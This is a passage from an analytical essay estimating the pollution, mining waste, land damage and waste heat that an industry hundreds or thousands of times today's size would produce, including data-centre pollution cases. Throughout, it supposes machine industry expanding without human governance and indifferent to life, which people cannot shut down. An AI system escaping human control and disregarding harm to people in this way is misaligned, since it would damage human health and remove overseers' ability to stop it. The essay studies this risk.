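The two main CFCs last about 50 and 100 years in the atmosphere. Factories made around a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s. Emissions today are about a tenth of that and come mostly from leaks in old equipment. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which production had kept growing by 3% a year, which would bring it to roughly ten times its late-1980s level by 2065. By then, the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and people in cities as far north as Washington would get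 sunburned within about five minutes.

Ozone loss seems less likely than acid rain or warming, because machine industry would have to return to CFCs to cause it, and people have largely abandoned them. Machine industry would need a great deal of cooling, and CFCs don't burn or corrode pipes, but it would inherit factories that make other refrigerants that work about as well.

### Fluorinated gases from chip making

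Chip plants use nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃) to clean silicon deposits out of their equipment. An electrical discharge breaks up the gas, and the freed fluorine removes the silicon by reacting with it to form another gas. Plants also etch circuits with sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) and carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄). Some NF₃, SF₆ and CF₄ passes through intact and escapes unless a burner at the exhaust destroys it.

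These gases absorb heat that would otherwise escape to space, at wavelengths where the air is fairly transparent, and their strong bonds make them last a long time. They are not toxic to people at ordinary concentrations.

| Gas | Warming per tonne over 100 years, compared with carbon dioxide | Lifetime | Rough emissions today |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF₃ | 17,000 times | 570 years | 3,000–4,000 tonnes a year |
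| SF₆ | 24,000 times | About 1,000 years | 9,000 tonnes a year |
| CF₄ | 7,000 times | 50,000 years | 14,000 tonnes a year |

Most emitted SF₆ leaks from high-voltage switches, and aluminium smelters emit much of the CF₄. An electric industry would need many switches and chips and a lot of aluminium.

Emissions of SF₆ now add about 0.0002 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface each year. By comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by around 3 °C.

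| Size of industry | SF₆ emitted a year | Time for SF₆ alone to match doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 9,000 tonnes | Never, because it breaks down too soon |
| 10 times | 90,000 tonnes | Never, for the same reason |
| 250 times | 2.3 million tonnes | 80 years |
| 2,500 times | 23 million tonnes | 8 years |

The last two times are somewhat too short, because each extra tonne traps less heat once the gas blocks most of its own wavelengths. Eight years of emissions at the largest size would also use about as much fluorine as there is in all known deposits of fluorspar, its main ore, although phosphate rock contains much more. Emissions per unit could fall if switch makers moved to vacuum switches, which already exist for many uses, or rise if chips and power lines became a larger share of industrial output.

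### Mercury, dioxins and PFAS

Coal burning, smelting and small-scale gold mining put about 2,200 tonnes of mercury into the air each year. The vapour travels around the world before it settles. Bacteria in mud and seawater turn some of it into methylmercury, which passes from plankton to small fish to large fish and becomes more concentrated at each step. Methylmercury damages the human brain, especially before birth. At 250 times today's rate, industry would put more mercury into the air in one year than people have in all of history.

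Dioxins are molecules made of carbon rings joined by oxygen, with chlorine atoms attached. They form by accident when waste containing chlorine burns and the smoke cools slowly in contact with metal dust. The world emits only about 100 kilograms a year, weighted by toxicity, but dioxins dissolve in fat, so they build up in meat, milk and the human body.

PFAS are a class of thousands of compounds built around carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry. Chip makers use them in light-sensitive coatings, seals and lubricants. Few organisms can break carbon-fluorine bonds, and many PFAS break down naturally only into smaller PFAS. Total emissions are poorly known, and estimates for one family between 1951 and 2015 range from about 2,600 to 21,400 tonnes. The US drinking water limit for two common types is four parts per trillion, so a small leak can push a large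 reservoir over the limit.

Very hot furnaces destroy dioxins and PFAS, and filters can catch most of the mercury from a chimney. A machine that tolerates all three pollutants doesn't need these furnaces or filters.

### Turchin's estimate of chemical risk

In *Global Catastrophic Risks by Chemical Contamination*, Turchin concludes that the risk of a chemical bringing down civilisation is low, under 0.1% for this century. Turchin argues that such a chemical would have to spread worldwide, survive in the environment, resist clean-up and act slowly or indirectly, because people would notice a fast poison and shut down its source.

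Candidate pollutants include dioxins, mercury, cadmium, chlorinated pesticides and stable gases such as CFCs. An explosion of vapour at a chemical plant could release dioxins. At Seveso in Italy in 1976, a leak that Turchin puts at about 25 kilograms contaminated 17 square kilometres. It killed 3,300 animals within days, and almost 200 people developed a severe form of acne, but there were no confirmed human deaths. Turchin judges SF₆ prohibitively expensive as a deliberate weapon, but an industry 2,500 times today's size would unintentionally emit it at a dangerous rate.

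Another possible pollutant is hydrogen sulphide from a sea without oxygen. Fertiliser and warming could let the bacteria that produce it take over large areas of water. In one model that Turchin cites, an area the size of the Black Sea gives off four billion tonnes a year, enough to raise the concentration in the air to about 100 parts per million. The gas is toxic at that level and kills at once at 500 to 1,000 parts per million. On present trends, fertiliser runoff would take centuries or millennia to trigger such an event.

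Turchin himself has substantial doubts. A poison that acts slowly enough to escape notice gives people time to have children first, so the criteria partly contradict each other. Better filters and safer manufacturing should also arrive before most of these substances build up. Some of the evidence for concern is also weak. The paper lists rising autism diagnoses and falling sperm counts as possible signs of contamination, but wider diagnosis explains much of the autism trend, and researchers still dispute the decline in sperm counts.

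Turchin's low estimate assumes that people can shut a factory down. If they can't, a chemical no longer has to be slow or hard to detect to be a threat, and ordinary sulphur dioxide becomes a candidate. The estimate is therefore reasonable for an industry under human control, but is of little use for one that expands without regard for life.

### Gas turbines at xAI's data centres

The AI industry already causes pollution on a small scale. Elon Musk's xAI ran up to 35 gas turbines without a permit at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). In 2025 regulators allowed 15 of them to run until 2027.

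xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The fleet reached about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide around the site. Turbines produce this gas because their flames are hot enough to combine nitrogen and oxygen from the air. Between April and July 2026, the amount above the site was about 50% higher than in the two previous years, the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations since 2020. The increase extended downwind and grew as more turbines arrived. About 116,000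 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. The nearest official monitor for the gas is 25 kilometres away.

The satellite evidence for the source is strong. The health estimate is less certain because it comes from models of how the gas turns into fine particles. Qiang and colleagues estimate 4.4 early deaths a year, or about 8.5 with a different assumption about how deadly the particles are. Both figures leave out asthma, ozone and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

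Nearly all the damage comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Fitting it to every turbine would prevent 88% of the estimated deaths. The health benefits are worth about 1.5 times the cost on a new turbine used for 30 years, but only 0.18 times the cost over a single year on one site. If Mississippi counted only deaths within its own borders, even the 30-year ratio would fall below 0.3, because over 80% of the deaths happen elsewhere.

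The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. Its lawyers first estimated that the plant could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) gives a later figure of over 5,000. Both figures are for potential emissions, while Qiang and colleagues estimate actual emissions at about 1,900 tonnes. The US Justice Department tried to stop the case, arguing that the military relies on xAI's models, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The court refused on 19 October. On 30 October it also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines don't count as mobile sources. As of that ruling, it had not decided whether to order an immediate halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*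 (2026).

Mississippi's regulator replied that the ruling doesn't bind it. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the same regulator is seeking fines because construction at Southaven began without permits to control polluted rainwater. Inspectors found no protection around storm drains at one site. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*, reports that the state's permit board upheld approval for 41 permanent turbines in November. That permit does require catalytic reduction. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that by early December Colossus 2 had a grid connection and the company had agreed to remove 69 temporary turbines by about the following July.

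### The national cost of data-centre pollution

In *Health-Informed Computing*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) use an Environmental Protection Agency screening model to estimate the harm from all US data centres, including the power plants that supply them and their backup diesel generators. They estimate about 430 deaths and $6.7 billion in health costs for 2023. If demand grows fast, these would rise to about 1,300 deaths and $20.9 billion in 2028, or 3.5% of the harm from all US fuel burning, excluding vehicles. The model's emissions data reflect regulations as of May 2018, which the researchers acknowledge is a major uncertainty.

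Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, uses data on some 2,800 facilities to estimate the damage in 2025 at about $25 billion, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. Greenhouse gases account for 80% of that. Air pollution accounts for the remaining $5 billion or so, which is 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half the rate that Han and colleagues' results imply for 2023. Muller uses more recent emissions and counts only deaths, which probably explains part of the difference.

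The blogger Andy Masley argues that readers easily mistake the $20 billion figure for a sign of a national crisis. His *a crash course on us air pollution* puts US deaths from outdoor air pollution at about 83,000 a year. He expects data centres to remain a minor cause nationally, though a serious one locally in places like Memphis. Han and colleagues themselves call the national effect modest. Masley seems right about the current size of the air pollution problem, but he leaves out climate damage, which makes up most of Muller's total.

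### Who made industry clean up

US sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by roughly 95% from their peak, according to Masley, because of a trading scheme for pollution permits, the closure of coal plants and scrubbers. A scrubber sprays chimney gas with wet limestone, which turns the sulphur into gypsum:

2SO₂ + 2CaCO₃ + O₂ + 4H₂O → 2CaSO₄·2H₂O + 2CO₂

A flue-gas scrubber removes over 90% of the sulphur from a power station's exhaust and uses perhaps 1 to 2% of the station's output. In 2005 Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that by 2010 the US acid rain programme would cost about $3 billion a year and bring benefits worth $122 billion a year, mostly because people would live longer.

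The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs. Richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to alternatives. The ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 state by around 2040. When emissions of one CFC rose again after 2012, scientists at independent monitoring stations traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

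People made both changes because they feared for their health, crops and forests, and they had scientists to find the cause and governments to enforce a remedy. That pressure can weaken even while people are in charge. Former EPA officials warn that staff cuts will make it harder to monitor pollution as data centres multiply, according to Business Report's *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from US data center surge*. In an industry that people don't govern, Chestnut and Mills's comparison would include almost no benefits. A few savings would remain, such as sulphuric acid for processing ore and less waste of expensive NF₃, but none would give an operator a reason to catch mercury.

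Abatement costs so little, though, that competition would eliminate it only slowly. If a scrubber slowed a firm's growth by 1.5%, a rival without scrubbers would be only about an eighth larger by the time both had grown roughly 2,500-fold. A system that cared even slightly about people could easily accept that disadvantage, and so could one that copied existing designs without considering what each part was for. If industry grew to 250 times today's size, more than 99% of power stations would be new, so it would matter a great deal whether their designs still included scrubbers.

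## Mining waste and damage to soil and land

A mine can leak acid for centuries after it closes, whereas a coal plant stops releasing sulphur the day it shuts down. Mine waste stays in place and keeps reacting with air and water. Someone has to keep treating the acidic water long after the mine has stopped earning money, and an industry that disregarded harm to organisms would have little reason to do so.

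### Why metal production makes mostly waste

The best iron ores are more than 60% iron, but most other metals make up only a tiny part of the rock that contains them. The ore needed for one tonne of metal is

ore = 1 ÷ (g × r),

where g is the grade, or the share of metal in the ore, and r is the recovery, or the share of that metal that the plant gets out. Copper ore now has a grade of about 0.6%. If the plant recovers 90% of the copper, a tonne of metal takes about 185 tonnes of ore. The plant grinds the ore to powder, separates out the copper minerals and discards the other 184 tonnes as tailings, the ground rock and process water left after processing.

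Many plants recover less than 90% of the copper. S&P Global (2026) puts average recovery over more than three decades at 69%, which would mean about 240 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper. *Towards Zero Harm* (Global Tailings Review, 2020) reports that mines worldwide milled 4.2 billion tonnes of ore in 2016 to get 20.1 million tonnes of copper. That is 208 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper, which falls between these figures. To reach the ore, mines also dug out 10.8 billion tonnes of rock with too little copper to be worth milling, or nearly 540 more tonnes per tonne of copper.

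These ratios have been getting worse. According to AME, a mining consultancy, the average grade of mined copper ore fell from 0.75% in 2005 to 0.56% in 2023. At 90% recovery, producing a tonne of copper now takes about 198 tonnes of ore, up from 148. AME expects the grade to hold steady for some years because several rich mines have opened, but the long-term trend is down. *Acid test*, an article on the International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook, reports a 40% fall since 1991.

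Mining now produces between 9 and 16 billion tonnes of tailings a year. *Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks* (Franks, Stringer and colleagues, 2021) gives an estimate of 13 billion tonnes, or about 10 cubic kilometres. *Tailings Reduction Strategies* (Earthworks, 2026) gives 16 billion, out of 100 billion tonnes of mine waste of all kinds.

Estimates of the total amount of tailings in storage differ much more. *Re-imagining tailings* (Cartwright, Chavez Matus and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 282 billion tonnes, or a little over 200 cubic kilometres. *State of World Mine Tailings Portfolio 2020* (World Mine Tailings Failures, 2020) projected 640 cubic kilometres by 2025, about three times as much. There is no public inventory to check these estimates against. When investors asked 726 companies about their tailings in 2019, only 107 disclosed anything.

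### How waste rock makes acid

Copper, nickel, lead and zinc often occur in sulphide ores, which usually also contain pyrite, a compound of iron and sulphur (FeS₂). Pyrite is rarely worth selling, so it goes into the waste. It can last for millions of years deep underground, where little oxygen reaches it. Blasting and grinding expose far more of its surface to air and rain, which attack it:

2FeS₂ + 7O₂ + 2H₂O → 2Fe²⁺ + 4SO₄²⁻ + 4H⁺

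The H⁺ is acid, and the iron is now dissolved in the water. Oxygen then takes another electron from the iron:

4Fe²⁺ + O₂ + 4H⁺ → 4Fe³⁺ + 2H₂O

In acidic water this second reaction is very slow by itself. Some microbes live on the energy it releases, and they can speed it up by as much as a million times. *Influence of Extremophiles on the Generation of Acid Mine Drainage* notes that they can use this reaction even below pH 1. The altered iron then attacks more pyrite, this time without any oxygen:

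FeS₂ + 14Fe³⁺ + 8H₂O → 15Fe²⁺ + 2SO₄²⁻ + 16H⁺

The microbes convert the iron back, and the cycle continues until the pyrite runs out. *Socio-Environmental Risks Linked with Mine Tailings Chemical Composition* explains this process for copper and gold mines in Chile and Peru. The acid also dissolves arsenic, cadmium and copper from other minerals and carries them into streams. Where the acidic water meets cleaner water, much of the iron settles as orange mud and smothers the stream bed.

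The geochemists Kirk Nordstrom and Charles Alpers estimated that the sulphides left in Iron Mountain, a Californian mine that closed in 1963, could keep producing acid for about 3,000 years. Some of the water inside the mountain had a pH of −3.6, far more acidic than battery acid.

### What the drainage kills

Acid mine drainage kills fish and the small animals that live on stream beds. It pollutes tens of thousands of kilometres of streams worldwide, according to *Metabolic diversity of Ferrovaceae and potential contributions to iron oxidation*. The table gives rounded values for soft water, where metals are most poisonous. In hard water, calcium protects the gills, and fish can tolerate several times as much metal.

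| Condition | Effect on aquatic life | World Health Organization drinking-water guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Water fleas and young trout die within days at about 10–50 parts per billion | 2,000 parts per billion |
| Cadmium | Young trout die within days at about 1–5 parts per billion | 3 parts per billion |
| Arsenic | Many fish survive several days at thousands of parts per billion | 10 parts per billion |
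| Acidity | Mayflies disappear below about pH 5.5, most fish below about pH 4.5–5 | No health-based limit |

A stream can therefore have too much copper for trout but not too much for people to drink. With arsenic, however, fish can look healthy in water that could cause cancer in people who drink it over a lifetime, so living fish don't prove that a river is safe.

This water also damages machines. The acid and dissolved Fe³⁺ can take electrons from steel much faster than oxygen does in ordinary rusting. Iron also dissolves from the steel as copper from the water deposits on it. In concrete, the acid dissolves the calcium compounds that hold the sand and gravel together, while sulphate forms crystals that swell and crack what is left. Ordinary pumps and culverts may fail within months. Mine operators therefore use stainless steel pumps and plastic pipes, which protects the equipment but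 leaves the water just as poisonous.

### Sudbury, Norilsk and the Berkeley Pit

Nickel and copper smelting around Sudbury, in Ontario, Canada, began in the 1880s. Early operators roasted ore on open piles of burning wood. Sulphur dioxide and metal dust eventually left about 200 square kilometres bare and another 800 with stunted, patchy vegetation, and acid damaged some 7,000 lakes. The smelters have since cut their sulphur emissions by more than 90%. In 1978, the city began paying crews to spread crushed limestone on the blackened hills and sow grass. The crews, and later volunteers, also planted more than 10 million trees. Fish have returned to many of the lakes. The soil still contains a lot of copper and nickel, but lime makes these metals less soluble, so roots take up less of them.

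Norilsk, in Arctic Siberia, has a similar industry but has seen hardly any such recovery. Alexander Kirdyanov and colleagues studied tree rings from hundreds of living and dead conifers and reported in 2020 that pollution had destroyed 24,000 square kilometres of forest since the 1960s. The company that runs the smelters started capturing sulphur at one of its main plants only in 2023. Larches around Norilsk grow so slowly that a new forest would probably take a century or more, even if the pollution stopped today.

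The Berkeley Pit is a former copper mine in Butte, Montana. When the owners stopped pumping in 1982, groundwater began to flood the pit, reacting with the exposed rock on the way in. The lake holds around 190 billion litres and for many years had a pH of about 2.5. Several thousand migrating snow geese landed nearby during a storm in November 2016, and at least 3,000 died. Operators now use noise and lasers to scare birds off. They also pump out and treat water to keep the lake from rising high enough to leak into the town's groundwater, under an official plan with no end date.

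Sudbury recovered because its main pollution came from smelter chimneys and people could stop it. Acid drainage at the Berkeley Pit continues even though mining there has ended. Mine drainage is therefore a stronger objection than smelter emissions to the argument that an indifferent system might copy human designs, including scrubbers, without considering the purpose of each part. A copied scrubber works as long as its power station runs, but a closed mine needs pumping long after the site has stopped being useful to the industry. Machines would have a reason to keep pumping only if they needed the groundwater.

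### When tailings dams fail

Most mines pump their tailings as a wet slurry into a basin behind an earth dam. If the dam gives way, the slurry can flow like water. On 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at an iron mine near Brumadinho in Brazil and released 11.7 million cubic metres of tailings. S&P Global gives the death toll as 272, including two unborn children. Most of the dead worked for the mine, many of them in offices and a canteen below the dam. The mud polluted about 300 kilometres of the Paraopeba River.

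Hudson-Edwards, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Tailings storage facilities, failures and disaster risk*, count 257 failures of these facilities since 1915. The failures killed an estimated 2,650 people, or around 24 a year, and released about 250 million cubic metres of tailings. If deaths rose in proportion to mining, an industry 250 times as large would kill about 6,000 people a year this way, which would be terrible but would not threaten humanity as a whole.

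Mines have been slow to adopt safer ways of storing tailings. Franks and colleagues found that 18% of active dams raised in steps on top of their own tailings had reported stability problems, twice the rate for dams that grow outwards on firmer ground. The companies reported these problems themselves, so the true rates are probably higher. Removing most of the water from the tailings first is safer still, but only 3 to 6% of new facilities since 1970 have done this, because it usually costs more. Chile, Peru and Brazil eventually banned the riskiest type of dam. An industry run by machines would have no workers below its dams and no government to ban them, although it would still lose equipment when a dam burst.

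### How much land the tailings would cover

Mines worldwide produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to Flanagan's US Geological Survey summary, *Copper* (2026). The table assumes ore containing 0.6% copper, 90% recovery and S&P Global's density of 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre. The last column scales up Franks and colleagues' volume for all tailings.

| Size of industry | Copper tailings a year | Land covered 10 metres deep each year by copper tailings | By all tailings |
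|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4.2 billion tonnes | 280 km² | 1,000 km² |
| 10 times | 42 billion tonnes | 2,800 km² | 10,000 km² |
| 250 times | 1.06 trillion tonnes | 71,000 km² | 250,000 km² |
| 2,500 times | 10.6 trillion tonnes | 710,000 km² | 2.5 million km² |

An industry 250 times today's size would bury an area about as big as Ireland each year under copper tailings ten metres deep, and one 2,500 times today's size would bury an area slightly bigger than Texas. Including waste rock would roughly triple these areas. Ireland covers about 0.05% of the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, and Texas about 0.5%. Deeper piles would cover less land. Franks and colleagues list 27 facilities more than 140 metres high, and at that height a year's copper tailings from the smaller of these two industries would fit on about 5,000 square kilometres.

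The comparison looks more dramatic by weight, but weight is a poor guide to harm, since most human-made mass is concrete, gravel and brick, which are mostly inert. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimates that human-made mass came to outweigh all life on Earth in 2020, give or take six years, having recently doubled about every 20 years. This count covers solid objects still in use and leaves out waste. Living matter weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes when dry, and at 250 times today's output, one year of copper tailings would weigh nearly as much.

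Tailings do more harm if they spread. If a tenth of the copper in 0.6% ore is left behind, the tailings contain about 600 parts per million of copper, and crops start to suffer at around 100 parts per million in soil. Adding 100 parts per million to the top 20 centimetres of a square kilometre of soil would take about 26 tonnes of copper, mixed in evenly. One year's copper tailings from an industry 250 times today's size would contain enough to do this to about 24 million square kilometres, more than the world's roughly 16 million square kilometres of cropland. This is an upper limit, because nothing would spread the copper so evenly, much of it would stay locked inside mineral grains, and some soils hold copper tightly. But it shows that containment matters far more than the size of the pile.

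Dumping tailings in a river is often the cheapest way to get rid of them. The Ok Tedi copper mine in Papua New Guinea has done this since the 1980s, after a landslide ruined its unfinished tailings dam. By 2006 the sediment had killed or damaged about 1,600 square kilometres of forest, mostly by raising the river bed and flooding the trees. Rivers also deposit tailings on flood plains, which include some of the world's best farmland.

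Norilsk gives another rough estimate of the damage from careless metal production. It supplies under 2% of the world's copper, so an industry 10 times today's size would need at least 500 places like it. If each killed as much forest as Norilsk has, the total would be 12 million square kilometres, or 8% of all land. This probably overstates the damage per tonne of copper, because Norilsk also produces nickel and palladium, and Arctic forest is unusually fragile. The total is still far larger than the 2,800 square kilometres a year in the table, and smelter fumes would cause most of the damage.

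### Whether the copper would last

The two larger industries could sustain these figures only briefly, because they would run out of ore. Flanagan lists 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in identified resources and another 3.5 billion in deposits that geologists expect to exist but haven't found. Machines would use all of it in less than a year at 250 times today's output, or in about a month at 2,500 times. The tailings from all 5 billion tonnes, spread ten metres deep, would cover about 61,000 square kilometres.

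After that, the industry could turn to ordinary rock, which contains roughly 28 parts per million of copper. Each tonne of copper would take about 40,000 tonnes of rock. At 250 times today's output, the waste would cover a tenth of the world's land to a depth of ten metres every year. Only an operator desperate for copper would attempt this, because the metal is scattered through minerals that are hard to break down.

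Aluminium is a much better option than copper, and Binder expects it to replace copper in most electrical uses anyway. Half a tonne of aluminium carries as much current as a tonne of copper. Refining that half tonne leaves about 1 to 1.5 tonnes of red mud, a caustic waste, compared with 184 tonnes of tailings for the tonne of copper. Aluminium also makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Substituting it lowers the table's figures for copper more than any other change, although making aluminium takes a great deal of electricity.

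Recycling would help much less while the industry was growing fast. Flanagan puts scrap at about 30% of US copper supply, but most of that is factory offcuts. Copper from worn-out products meets only about 7% of US demand. If the stock of machines doubled every year and each machine lasted ten years, scrapped machines could supply only about a thousandth of the copper needed for new ones.

Mines can also put tailings back into the holes they came from. Cartwright and colleagues report that the aluminium company Hydro returns partly dried bauxite tailings to mined-out ground at Paragominas in Brazil. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, so some of it usually has to go elsewhere. Earthworks found no operating mine that had eliminated its tailings.

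### Mining the seabed

Potato-sized lumps called nodules cover parts of the deep Pacific floor. They contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and about 1% copper. Mining them requires no blasting, but the collecting machine also scrapes up the top few centimetres of mud and leaves a plume of sediment behind it.

Eva Stewart and colleagues (2025) studied a mining trial in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a large nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico. Two months after the mining machine passed, its tracks had 37% fewer small animals and 32% fewer species. Where only sediment from the plume had settled, the number of animals hadn't clearly changed, but the mix of species had. Daniel Jones and colleagues (2025) returned to the site of a 1979 test and found the tracks still visible after 44 years. Some animals had returned, but larger ones that live fixed in place were still scarce. Animals that need a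 hard surface won't regain it soon, because nodules grow only a few millimetres in a million years.

Ships also have to discharge muddy water after separating the nodules. Michael Dowd and colleagues (2025) found that particles from this waste are much less nutritious than the natural food at the depth where the trial released them. They estimate that just over half of the animal plankton there feed on particles of that size, so the waste could also affect the fish that eat the plankton. The trials were small and short, so they are weak evidence of what years of continuous mining would do.

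The Clarion-Clipperton Zone holds perhaps 230 million tonnes of copper. That would supply an industry 10 times today's size for a year, or one 250 times today's size for two weeks. Mining it would mean scraping millions of square kilometres of sea floor.

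## Waste heat from energy use

Crushing ore and scraping up the sea floor take a lot of energy, nearly all of which turns into heat. A dam can hold back tailings and a scrubber can catch sulphur, but machines can only get rid of heat by moving it elsewhere. The planet as a whole loses heat to space as infrared radiation, and it generally has to get warmer to radiate more.

### Where the energy goes

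A power station that runs on heat can't turn all of it into electricity. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, begin with the limit named after the French engineer Sadi Carnot:

η = 1 − T_C/T_H

Here η is the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work, and T_H and T_C are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. With steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 20 °C, the limit is 66%, and real power stations convert less. The remaining heat goes into a river or the air.

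The electricity turns into heat a little later. A conveyor belt loses its energy to friction, and a computer chip turns nearly all its power into heat. Smelting stores some energy in iron and aluminium, but the metals release it when they corrode. At today's output, about 2% of the energy people use is stored this way.

Fission and fusion emit no carbon dioxide when they run, but they still add heat to the Earth because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed inside atomic nuclei, just as burning coal releases energy that would have stayed underground. *Could waste heat become an environment problem in the future (centuries)?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about fusion plants fuelled with hydrogen from seawater, which would heat the Earth independently of the sun. Wind and hydroelectric power add little heat because the energy they capture would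 have become heat anyway.

In a 1969 paper quoted by Balbi and Lingam, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that if energy use kept growing at its current rate, the heat it released would be comparable to the heat Earth receives from the sun in under 200 years. His estimate is consistent with growth of about 5% a year, roughly the rate of the 1960s. Growth over the industrial era has averaged nearer 2%, and at that rate it would take about 440 years from now.

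### How much the heat would warm the Earth

Balbi and Lingam treat the Earth as a single surface that has to radiate away both the sunlight it absorbs and the heat that industry adds. They get

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

- ΔT is the rise in the average surface temperature.
- T₀ is the average surface temperature without the waste heat, about 288 kelvin (15 °C).
- Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth.
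- S is the sunlight that reaches a square metre facing the sun above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts.
- A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3.

The 4 appears because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the sunlight, so each square metre absorbs an average of 238 watts from the sun. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A small percentage increase in heat therefore raises the temperature by only a quarter of that percentage.

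Today's 20 TW comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. At 250 times today's industry, Q is 10, which is 4.2% of the sun's 238. The fourth root of 1.042 is about 1.0103, and 1.03% of 288 is 3 K. (A change of one kelvin, K, is the same size as a change of one degree Celsius.)

| Source of heat | Energy use | Watts per square metre | Warming by the formula | Rough warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
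| Today's data centres | 0.055 TW | 0.0001 | 0.00003 K | 0.0001 K |
| Today's industry | 20 TW | 0.04 | 0.01 K | 0.03 K |
| 10 times | 200 TW | 0.4 | 0.1 K | 0.3 K |
| 250 times | 5,000 TW | 10 | 3 K | 8 K |
| 2,500 times | 50,000 TW | 100 | 26 K | No stable temperature with oceans |

The formula understates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks. The main one comes from water vapour, a greenhouse gas, because air can hold about 7% more of it for each degree of warming. The last column uses the earlier rule for doubled carbon dioxide (3 K for 3.9 watts per square metre), which gives about two and a half times the formula's warming.

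That rule fails when the waste heat is large enough. In 2013 Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated that an Earth with an atmosphere full of steam can radiate only about 282 watts per square metre, however hot its surface gets. The sun already supplies 238, so the planet could not shed another 100. It would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated. By this simple calculation, the runaway would start at around 1,100 times today's energy use, although clouds and regions of dry air could raise or lower that threshold considerably.

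Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against climate simulations that Mark Flanner published in 2009. Flanner projected 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat over the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gives 0.36 K of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The test is weak because the formula ignores winds, which carry heat out of a region. Ignoring winds makes its estimate too high and ignoring water vapour makes it too low, so some of the agreement may come from these errors offsetting each other.

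### Why waste heat hardly matters yet

Greenhouse gases heat the Earth by about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much as waste heat does. Waste heat would still be a minor problem if industry grew to 10 times its present size. If that industry burned fossil fuel, the carbon dioxide could warm the planet by five degrees or more, while the heat from burning the fuel would add a few tenths of a degree.

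Toshiaki Ichinose and colleagues found in 1999 that buildings and traffic in central Tokyo already gave off more than 400 watts per square metre in the daytime, four times the worldwide average in the table's last row. People can live there because wind carries the heat to cooler places. That would not work if industry heated the whole world, because there would be no cooler places.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) predicts that heat will become the main limit on AI in the coming decades. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW. This use would have to grow about 90,000-fold, or 16 to 17 doublings, to warm the planet by 3 K according to the formula. An industry that doubles every year or two could conceivably grow that much within decades.

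Zhu and Zhu argue that the danger could come much sooner because ecosystems may tip suddenly instead of degrading smoothly. They define a maximum rate of heat release but never give it a value, so it's hard to know what evidence would count against their claim. They also suggest that AI could offset its own heat by making society less wasteful, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. This might work while data centres are small. But people use about 20 TW, so even if AI eliminated all human energy use, the saving would offset just 0.4% of the heat from an industry that used 250 times as much.

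### How long until the planet is too hot

Balbi and Lingam conclude that any civilisation on a planet like Earth would lose habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. They count from around 1800, when people used about 0.7 TW.

Starting from today instead, the time to reach a given power P from the present power P₀ is

t = ln(P/P₀) ÷ ln(1 + a),

where a is the yearly growth rate. A one-year doubling time means that a is 1. The table uses the paper's three danger levels and the warming formula without feedbacks.

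| Warming | What happens | Multiple of today's energy use | Time at 1% a year | Time if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Most species die out in one set of simulations | 510 | 630 years | 9 years |
| 12 K | Much of the land becomes too hot and humid for people | 1,050 | 700 years | 10 years |
| 42 K | The Earth begins to lose its water to space | 4,300 | 840 years | 12 years |

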